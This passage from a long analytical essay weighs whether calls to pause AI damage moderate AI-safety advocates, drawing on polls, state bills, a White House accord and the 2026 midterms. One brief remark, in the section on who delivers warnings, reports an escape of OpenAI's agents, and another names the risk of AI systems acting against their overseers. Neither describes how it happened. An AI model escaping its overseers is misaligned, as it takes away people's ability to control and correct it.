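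For his analysis in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts from X. He identified dozens of accounts promoting these claims and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", attacking the research group METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine were circulating before September and became much more common after Coxon resigned.

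Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House, according to Johnston. They included Leading the Future, an election group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others. But he also found many posts from people with no known industry connections, including a few on the left who think warnings about AI are industry hype.

Johnston searched for hostile posts, so his results can show who wrote them, but not how common hostility was among everyone who discussed Coxon. The sudden rise could come from coordination, or from many people reacting to the same famous resignation in the same week. A financial tie to the industry doesn't show which explanation is right, since an investor in AI may attack AI safety on instructions, out of self-interest, or because he sincerely thinks it is nonsense. The results also depend on human judgment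 in choosing the keywords and the nine categories.

Johnston is also a party to the dispute. He helped trace the "John Doomer" account, and his job is to expose campaigns like this one. He concedes that well-funded groups are promoting concern about AI and that they deserve scepticism too. Critics could at least check his strongest evidence, the list of accounts and what they posted.

### Did the attackers need radical demands?

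None of the four lines of attack described above concerns a treaty, a pause or a shutdown. The attacks on METR fit especially poorly with the view that moderates suffer for radicals' demands. Johnston thinks METR attracted attention because Amodei's essay had called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, which is a modest proposal by the standards of this debate. The attackers targeted the people who might carry it out and used their funders and social circles against them.

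In some ways, accusations of serving large AI companies fit moderates better than radicals. Contrary Research's *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?* quotes Vice President JD Vance suggesting at the 2025 Paris AI summit that when a "massive incumbent" requests safety rules, people should ask whether those rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. A large company can afford audits that might ruin a small competitor, so a mild auditing law can look like a way to keep competitors out. Advocates who want to shut down OpenAI are much harder to accuse of secretly working for it.

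Attacks on moderates also began long before Coxon resigned. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, and Jason Kwon of OpenAI separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. According to *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026), more than a dozen conservative influencers published suspiciously similar posts in January 2026 against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The bill drew the same kind of attack even though few requests should appeal more to American conservatives than one that hurts China.

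The September attacks rose sharply just after two very public warnings, one of which asked the industry to slow down. A critic of calls to slow AI could still reasonably argue that the warnings may have provoked the campaign, even if the attackers then complained about something else. Opponents who fear a slowdown will use whatever criticism is available, and a list of donors is easier to post than an argument about treaties. If this is what happened, moderates were harmed by a call to slow AI that most of them had not made.

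But this makes it harder to say which advocates should have kept quiet. Anthropic's chief executive made the call, and one of his employees gave the warning. Disbanding PauseAI in 2024 would not have prevented either. The two statements also gave moderates new opportunities. Johnston reports that polling by Blue Rose Research suggested AI had gained more importance to voters in one week than in the previous year, and that many lawmakers began to call for regulation.

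Johnston believes the backlash is working "in many ways" and points out that the White House joined in. That is evidence that powerful people took part, but it is weak evidence that the campaign changed anyone's mind, because Sacks had been making similar accusations from inside the White House a year earlier. The Blue Rose result doesn't settle the matter either, since a voter can think that AI is important and that the people warning about it are frauds. As with the firebomb, there is a detailed record of the blame, but counting hostile posts doesn't measure the damage.

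Later political developments were mixed. Trump had dinner with Amodei, called him "fantastic" and soon afterwards announced a voluntary safety agreement with AI companies, according to Zvi's *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*. The Speaker of the House said that "a little oversight" would be appropriate, including outside audits. But Zvi expected another attempt at a moratorium on state AI laws before the end of the year. The dinner is also poor evidence of how AI safety charities were doing, because a president can befriend the head of a rich company while his staff keep ignoring charities with the same concerns.

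METR's experience is more useful, since it was one of the campaign's named targets. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed METR among four organisations that would examine its models from inside the company. Two months of abuse, some of it from a group that Brockman helps to fund, had not discredited METR enough for OpenAI to exclude it. But METR has skills that an AI company needs after a series of embarrassing incidents. A senator might have been less willing to meet a group that had only a proposal for incident reporting to offer.

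## Do warnings about extinction harm other AI causes?

People who study biased hiring software or badly paid data workers share a reputation with people who predict human extinction, though they didn't choose to. Some of them believe that warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, have made their work harder. They mostly want stricter rules for AI companies, so their complaint is hard to dismiss as industry lobbying.

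The complaint became prominent in 2023, within days of the pause letter. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published a reply from the researchers whose well-known critique of language models, "Stochastic Parrots", the letter had cited. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They said the letter addressed none of the harms already happening, including exploitation of workers, theft of data and concentration of power in a few hands. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of them, Margaret Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

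Two months later, the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that such warnings direct regulators toward imaginary dangers while AI already contributes to discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* added that talk of all-powerful machines encourages investment and lets executives dominate the debate.

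These complaints combine two kinds of harm, lost attention and lost trust. A legislator with time for one hearing on AI may spend it on extinction instead of bias in hiring software. This can happen even if she respects everyone involved, and a second hearing would fix it. Or she may decide that anyone who worries about AI is a crank or is secretly helping OpenAI, and stop listening to the bias researchers too. Only this loss of trust is well-poisoning, but the critics of 2023 complained mostly about lost attention.

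### Does extinction distract people from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim on the public in 2024. The 10,800 participants were all American except for 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

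Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, or how much it would matter if it happened. These are the estimated effects of reading about extinction:

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (5-point scale) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (5-point scale) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
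| Impact of immediate harm (10-point scale) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (10-point scale) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people take extinction more seriously and, in the first study, made them slightly more worried about immediate harms. Those effects remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested. The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and there was no such drop in the larger third study. Whichever headlines they had read, participants consistently thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

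However, a participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while committee time and front-page space are limited. Attention to superintelligence can therefore leave less of both for problems such as hiring software. Participants also read five headlines once, while the critics are complaining about years of coverage. Hoes worded the finding cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

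The experiments also provide almost no evidence about lost trust. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for AI regulation and feelings towards AI, but not trust in the people giving the warnings. A participant could remain as worried about bias as before but become less inclined to believe the next person who campaigned about it.

Later research has not settled the question. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), calls the distraction claim "contested". It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. Both could be right, because voters may keep worrying about bias while officials omit it from their agendas.

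### What officials and funders did

Kayser-Bril makes the boldest claim about officials in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). He compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by casting doubt on evidence of harm. He argues that AI companies fight it by drawing attention to future harm instead. He notes that a European Commission document from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and seconds later praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months after that, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

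The order of events fits his theory, but it also fits other explanations. ChatGPT came out between 2021 and 2023, so politicians had reason to lengthen their lists of risks whatever the companies said. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly argues that ChatGPT could have increased both investment and fears of extinction. Politicians who want European companies to catch up with American ones also have a reason to weaken AI laws, even if they have never thought about extinction.

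Other decisions from 2023 give mixed evidence. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at about the same time, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Funders also continued to support the critics. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, an increase of about two-thirds in annual funding. However, DAIR might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

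The critics may have regained any attention they lost to warnings about extinction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* reports that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 summit in Paris. It supports the shift, arguing that resources are limited and other AI risks are more urgent. But officials who stop discussing extinction don't necessarily turn their attention to bias instead. At the same summit, JD Vance warned that safety rules might serve the largest companies.

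The public also seems to have kept its older worries about AI after Jacob Coxon's resignation put extinction at the centre of the news in September 2026. An Associated Press poll published the following week found about two-thirds of Democrats very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans were still concerned about jobs in September.

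A third poll from that month is a problem for Kayser-Bril's argument. If warnings of extinction led people to leave regulation to the companies, self-regulation should have been popular in a month full of such warnings. Yet The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which many people doubted that AI companies could regulate themselves, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Legislators might still prefer voluntary rules, but they couldn't claim that a frightened public wanted them.

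### Should safety advocates join other causes?

If fear of extinction doesn't reduce people's other worries about AI, safety advocates might gain by joining the people who have those worries. Transformer argued for this in an April 2026 article on the movement's insularity. In a 2025 poll, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, who ran the left-wing side of Humans First, told the magazine that talk of extinction would not get hundreds of people to a protest, but that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would. He called these issues "symptoms" of a group of unaccountable billionaires gathering enormous power.

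McCoy also argued that AI safety can't outspend the industry, so its bargaining power has to come from allies who already have members and votes. He said Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and the organised groups that turn up will shape the law.

Some research supports him on persuasion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and they report that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, extinction warnings are losing the competition for public attention that worried the ethics researchers.

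The two groups can work together without faking agreement, because some laws would serve both. In its reply to the pause letter, DAIR asked for rules that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products do. A group that worries about extinction could sincerely support most of these rules. Brauner and Chan, two researchers who worked on AI safety, likewise argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

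Leicht fears that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns about AI would drop extinction from whatever law it won. Transformer replies that extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns, so people worried about it have little to lose. That may be true of public opinion, but they have more to lose in legislation. A few experts can sometimes get a clause about dangerous AI capabilities into a bill without public support, and a large coalition might trade that clause away for something its members want more.

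The shared diagnosis may also be wrong. A reader of Transformer's article objected that losing control of an AI system is not an extension of losing jobs to it. A union could win every protection it asked for without changing the risk that an AI system acts against its overseers.

Attempts to broaden the movement's appeal can backfire quickly. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer who wanted the movement to "run full speed ahead" towards worried parents and opponents of data centres. It parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the remark and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the labs down.

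### The climate comparison

The forum post *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety advocates should stick to one cause. Its example is an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies to Congress and raises money to deflect it, but spends her evenings posting about zoning reform. People would start to wonder how worried she really was, and they might also come to see the asteroid as a political issue, like zoning.

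The post accepts that AI safety is political, since its advocates ask governments for licences, treaties and limits on computing power. It objects to "hobby politics", such as a safety researcher's opinions on immigration or the Middle East. Each of these opinions loses the whole movement some goodwill among people who disagree.

The post's evidence is climate change, which became partisan even though campaigners could appeal to people's concern for their children and for polar bears. Fossil fuel companies spent billions over decades presenting it as a left-wing project, and its usual remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, already appealed to the left. Activists then took up so many other left-wing causes that sceptical Republicans felt sure climate action was part of a broader left-wing agenda.

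This history supports the warning less than it seems to. If the companies had decades and billions to spend, and the remedies already sounded left-wing, climate change might have become a partisan issue even if activists had never mentioned their other causes. There is no equally prominent but more disciplined climate movement to compare with. Still, the proposed precautions would take little effort. Safety organisations would take no position on unrelated subjects, their public figures would keep their other causes to themselves, and both would build support in each party.

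Campaigners could still form an alliance over AI and jobs, or AI and surveillance, because those subjects are more than side interests for people who want to regulate AI. But such an alliance might still look like one party's agenda. McCoy's approach depends on the assumption that resentment of billionaires can bring in people who would never attend a protest about superintelligence. Some of Transformer's readers expected it to repel Republicans instead. One reader thought mass unemployment and extinction could both alarm Trump's supporters if campaigners described them in those supporters' own terms.

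If McCoy is right, Republican support should hold up as the coalition adds economic grievances, but if his critics are right, it should fall with each added cause that Republicans associate with the left. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, from opposite ends of American politics, headlined a Washington forum called the Pro-Human Assembly. But the left and right wings of Humans First had already split in April.

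Polls suggest that the answer depends on which cause the coalition adds. In a Politico poll reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The gap was much wider on the environment, where about four in ten Republicans and two-thirds of Democrats told the Associated Press that they were highly concerned about AI's effects, although support for limits on new data centres hardly differed by party. The questions were different, so the gaps are only roughly comparable. Still, a campaign that shifted its focus from extinction to carbon emissions would probably lose Republicans, while one that shifted to local data centres might not.

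A commenter on the "second cause" post thought the mistake was courting Republicans. The commenter argued that the left already wanted to suppress AI, and that safety advocates' aversion to the left had led many of them to take jobs at AI companies and speed up the race. The reply was that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, and so rejects the central premise of AI safety. Hanna and Bender, for instance, liken chatbots to "enormous Magic 8 Balls". People who think AI hardly works and people who think it may kill everyone can support the same disclosure law, but they will have trouble agreeing on what to tell the public.

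### Company leaders as messengers

Ethics researchers and pause campaigners do share a distrust of executives who warn about the product they are selling. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the extinction statement, argued that industry leaders should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments if they sincerely thought existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out. None of them did so, and Kayser-Bril makes the same point about Elon Musk and the other executives who signed the pause letter and then didn't pause.

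The test is too strict for someone who fears systems several generations away, or who thinks rivals would continue without them. Executives may also have seen more than their critics. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them. But it also acknowledges that almost every version of the executives' message sounds suspicious, because anyone told that AI may become terribly dangerous will ask why the speaker is racing to build it.

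Some critics distrust AI companies' warnings about AI. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport accuses the companies of "doom trolling" and asks them to sell their products like a normal business. When Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow AI, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute called such announcements a way to "manufacture public trust".

Most people are less cynical, though the cynical minority is still a large audience to lose. About half of the 2,064 Americans in the Politico poll thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% called the warnings marketing, according to *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. The poll took place just after Dario Amodei called for slower development, which may have made executives look more sincere than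 usual.

This suspicion can spread to people who have never worked for an AI company. In the discussion of *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety*, one participant said that listeners take a stranger for a "tech bro" if he says AI might kill everyone but opposes a moratorium on data centres, because they can easily imagine Altman and Amodei exaggerating the danger to create hype. Another participant objected that many reasonable policies lie between a moratorium and cheering for the companies. That is true, but a listener who has never heard of those policies can't use them to tell a moderate from a lobbyist.

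A moderate who praises the companies and asks only for mild rules could therefore do the kind of damage that critics expect from radicals. Our legislator might turn away the group that wants incident reporting because it sounds like OpenAI.

The effect of a warning may depend a lot on who gives it. Amodei and others had been giving Axios warnings like Coxon's for years, but Coxon's got Congress's attention, though he had worked at Anthropic for only four months. Because he gave up his job to speak, his warning was hard to dismiss as marketing for his employer. But the escape of OpenAI's agents had already made Washington nervous, and his resignation might have gone unnoticed in a quieter month.

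In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei says the way to regain trust is by "actually curing cancer", not by running a cheerful advertising campaign. A cure would certainly make his promises more believable. It would do less to make his warnings more believable, because his company would then have even more to sell.

Distrust of AI companies could also help people who want them regulated. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* notes that distrust tends to lead to demands for stricter rules, as it did for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. But it also gives the example of vaccines, where many people who distrust them believe that drug companies put profit before safety and have captured the regulators who are supposed to check them. If suspicion of AI companies spreads in the same way, people will also distrust the outside evaluators who now work inside OpenAI, however honest their reports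 are.

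## Is slowing AI politically unpalatable, and to whom?

The objection's first two premises are that a plan to slow AI will probably fail and that an important audience will dislike it. These are separate claims, since a plan that most voters like can still fail because the president dislikes it. Voters, legislators, the White House and AI companies have reacted to the idea very differently. Critics often merge the two premises into the claim that slowing AI is politically impossible.

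### What voters say they want

In late September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll followed Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, but those warnings can't have created this view, because Tech Newsday had already reported a figure of 71%, from a different pollster, in May (*Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

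Thinking that AI is moving too fast doesn't commit anyone to a policy. Four other polls asked about policies, from more regulation to a permanent ban:

- Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from a watchdog group that wants stricter rules, cites a YouGov poll from September 2024 about "more regulation" of the AI industry.
- Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes a survey of 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025. It asked about "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until regulations were stronger.
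- Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults that autumn. It asked about several approaches, including an "immediate pause" until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe.
- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey that made 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies.

| Policy | Alternative on offer | Support | Poll |
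|---|---|---|---|
| More regulation of the AI industry | None | 72% | YouGov, in Public Citizen |
| Slow, heavily regulated development | None | Nearly three-quarters | Bryson Gillette |
| Temporary pause until rules are stronger | None | 67% | Verasight |
| Immediate pause until proven safe | None | Just under two-thirds | Bryson Gillette |
| Ban on more powerful AI until proven safe | No regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute |
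| The same ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute |
| Never developing superhuman AI | Developing it on various conditions | 30% | Bryson Gillette |

The AI Policy Institute's "ban" would have applied only to systems more powerful than today's, and only until research showed that they were safe, so it was close to what other pollsters called a pause. It beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory standards by 66% to 21%. Most voters seem to see a pause as an acceptable second choice, better than leaving the companies alone but worse than safety rules that let development continue.

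Campaigners for a pause can't claim that two-thirds of the public is behind them, because much of that support disappears when people are also offered a milder policy. But people prefer a pause to the status quo by more than three to one, so critics can't say the public finds the idea absurd. Most people who like the idea of a pause seem to prefer the milder policy, so a group that wants milder rules can simply propose them.

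Results also depend heavily on how pollsters ask. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Taken literally, that is a conditional ban on superintelligence, and it had about four times the support of the ban that lost to mandatory standards. But respondents only had to agree or disagree with a reasonable-sounding sentence, and the pollsters didn't offer an alternative or mention its downsides.

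The pollsters are not all neutral. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published the Bryson Gillette survey under the title *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Respondents read that many researchers think AI could go from expert to superhuman level within months or even weeks, which may have made them more inclined to support a pause. But they also answered questions about benefits, and 83% thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Many of those people must also have supported a pause.

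### Costs, China and party

Most of the AI Policy Institute's policy questions included the strongest objection to each option, so the support it found isn't just a reaction to a pleasant word like "safety". Across eight differently worded questions, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. But oversight has much smaller drawbacks than a pause, and a voter who accepts the drawbacks of safety tests might not accept waiting years for a new medicine.

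Competition with China is a harder test of public support for slowing AI. CBS News found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI without stopping it, but also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. People can hold both views if they hope China will slow down too, or if they have never had to choose. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten respondents to the poll Labow reports called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. That suggests they would choose control over competition, but the poll didn't test whether they would still do so after months of advertisements about Beijing, which a senator who backed a pause would face.

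Republicans and Democrats agree more about controlling AI than about how fast it is developing. In June the AI Policy Institute found gaps of only one to five points between the parties on an off switch for powerful AI, on making companies prove control before building superhuman AI, and on mandatory standards. In a September poll, 76% of Democrats but 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Trump had rejected a slowdown between the two polls, so voters may be starting to divide along party lines, as campaigners fear. But the two polls used different questions, so the gap on speed may already have existed in June.

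Results for smaller groups are less reliable. The AI Policy Institute found that voters under 35 were the least worried, with 41% more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Yet in September, 70% of people under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Young people may be excited about AI and still want it to arrive more slowly, or one of the samples may be unrepresentative.

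The second premise of the objection therefore looks false for the general public. Most Americans don't dislike the idea of slowing AI, and many like it. But they may not care enough to vote on it, since David Shor's polling had put AI low on their list of priorities before September.

### A modest bill that failed

California's Senate Bill 1047 is the best-known case against the idea that legislators who punish ambitious requests should be kinder to modest ones. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in 2024. It applied only to very large models, in practice those that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and publish a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire an outside auditor every year, protect whistleblowers, and have a way to shut a model down in an emergency.

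OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors and several California Democrats in Congress opposed California's SB 1047, even though it would not have stopped anyone from training a larger model. Anthropic said, after winning some amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His stated objection was partly that the bill regulated too little. He argued that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and so might give the public a false sense of security.

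Some campaigners had spent years hearing that a pause was a fantasy and that they should ask for something reasonable. When moderates made modest requests, the companies fought them anyway. These campaigners concluded that if companies resist every rule that would constrain them, moderates gain nothing by asking for little and have no goodwill from the companies for a pause campaign to damage.

That conclusion is too strong, because the bill was modest only compared with a pause. To AI companies and developers, it was radical. A duty to take reasonable care meant that the state's attorney general could sue a company, and developers who gave their models away worried that they would be liable for what other people did with them.

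Someone who believes in well-poisoning could also blame it for the bill's failure. Reason linked the bill to the pause campaign, and some legislators may have done the same. But the companies had enough reasons of their own to oppose the bill, and Newsom didn't mention a pause in his veto message.

### Narrower laws that passed

A year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. It left out the annual audits, the shutdown requirement and the general duty of care. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

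New York followed a similar course with the RAISE Act, which Assemblyman Alex Bores co-wrote. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would weaken it, and the legislature finalized it with amendments in 2026. From January 2027, it will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

So two of the largest American states have adopted the incident reporting that our imaginary group wanted from its legislator, more than two years after the pause letter and while PauseAI was campaigning. This is some of the best evidence against a strong version of the objection. Calls for a pause might still have set the moderates back, for example by keeping audits out of SB 53, but they did not make legislators refuse to discuss incident reporting.

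The two laws also support a simpler account of SB 1047: modest bills win acceptance, but this one wasn't modest enough. The failed bill may instead have helped its successor, because a law without audits or a shutdown requirement looks mild to someone who has just fought both. This would be the contrast effect from the radical flank experiments, produced by a bill rather than a protest group. A third possibility is that Newsom and the companies took the risks more seriously by 2025. Two states are too few to tell these explanations apart.

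The failure of his AI bill didn't ruin Wiener's career. He passed a law the next year, and in November 2026 San Francisco elected him to Congress. One career is weak evidence, especially in a city that was going to elect a Democrat anyway, but it counts against the view that proposing a doomed AI bill marks a politician as a crank.

Modest federal measures have sometimes failed because of who proposed them. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, which did little to slow them down. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Although nobody had asked for a pause, advocates who had worked with the White House instead of finding Republican sponsors in Congress lost much of what they had gained.

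### The 99–1 vote

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The House had already passed a ten-year version of the moratorium. Senators felt less strongly than the Senate margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn collapsed, and other senators presumably saw no point in voting for a measure that was going to fail.

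The vote showed that senators didn't want to be seen protecting AI companies from the states. Their voters seem to agree, since only 16% of those the AI Policy Institute polled would bar states from regulating AI. But a senator can defend a state's right to make AI laws and still oppose slowing AI. Some of the 99 mainly wanted to protect children, or country musicians, whose voices AI can copy. So while the vote is good evidence that the Senate will resist a ban on modest rules, it is almost no evidence of how senators would vote on a pause.

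The White House didn't accept the result, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Officials who will sue over incident reporting already oppose modest safety requests, so a pause campaign couldn't turn them against those requests.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei called for a slowdown in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, while Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg was less convinced and implied that the industry didn't need to slow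 down together.

Amodei was asking for less than PauseAI, and the part he could promise alone would not slow AI much. But OpenAI had opposed a bill requiring annual audits two years earlier, and now its chief executive was offering to let auditors work inside the company. Companies may find auditors easier to accept when they choose the auditors themselves and no attorney general can sue over the findings.

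The companies' political activity is also less impressive than what their leaders write. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* reported in April that OpenAI supported, and Anthropic opposed, an Illinois bill to shield OpenAI from liability for large-scale harms caused by its models. In September, however, OpenAI made the expensive decision to cancel the October release of its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Companies seem more willing to accept delays they control than delays a government could impose.

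Trump rejected the idea of slowing AI, saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He gave the usual reason, that China would gain an advantage. On 29 September six companies instead signed a voluntary accord with the White House, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

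The president had attacked people who warn about AI, then accepted outside audits in the accord within weeks of a call for something more ambitious. This is what we would expect if the more ambitious call made audits look moderate by contrast. But a voluntary accord is also a good way to head off a compulsory law, and a president who wanted to do that would have acted the same way. The contrast explanation will look better if Congress passes binding audits in 2027 and cites the accord as a precedent, while the explanation that the president wanted to avoid a law will look better if the White House cites the accord as proof that none is needed.

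Among the powerful audiences, the White House fits the second premise best, because it dislikes slowing AI and can do a great deal of harm to people who work on AI risk. But 67% of the public disapproves of how the president handles AI, according to Fortune, so being unpopular with him on this subject may be an advantage with other audiences.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the win partly to anger about data centres. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. That figure doesn't measure how many people based their vote on AI.

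Two networks of election groups spent heavily on AI policy. Public First, whose donors include Amodei, wants stricter rules, while Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that would override state laws. NDTV Profit gives these results:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
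| Spending on Alex Bores | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future's record looks much better, but it put most of its general election money into safe seats, where its candidates were likely to win anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a few days before the election that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, when the public was paying less attention, and then became much more careful.

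Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, a modest law by the standards of this debate, and Leading the Future spent millions to keep him out of Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. A legislator could reasonably conclude that even an incident-reporting law can attract $8 million of hostile advertising. But Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may therefore have helped defeat Bores without ending support for the law.

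The victory also lost the group support from donors. Greg Brockman of OpenAI backed out of a planned $25 million donation after the company's employees protested about the race, and the group's only named Democratic donor later distanced himself from it. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Some of the candidates the group backed were also unreliable. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect and supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

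Leading the Future spent more backing Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than any other general election candidate. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Her loss is weak evidence of how voters feel about AI, because 2026 was a bad year for Republicans in general. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, including those who wanted stricter AI rules. Measuring the effect of AI as an issue would require comparing candidates who campaigned on it with candidates of the same party, in similar districts, who did not.

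The election is some evidence that supporting AI rules does not ruin a candidate's chances. Besides Wiener, the new members of Congress include Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI law. Jon Ossoff won decisively in Georgia and complained in his victory speech that "tech titans" build bunkers while warning of human extinction. None of them campaigned mainly for an international halt, so the results are much stronger evidence about moderate requests than about radical ones.

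### Anger about data centres

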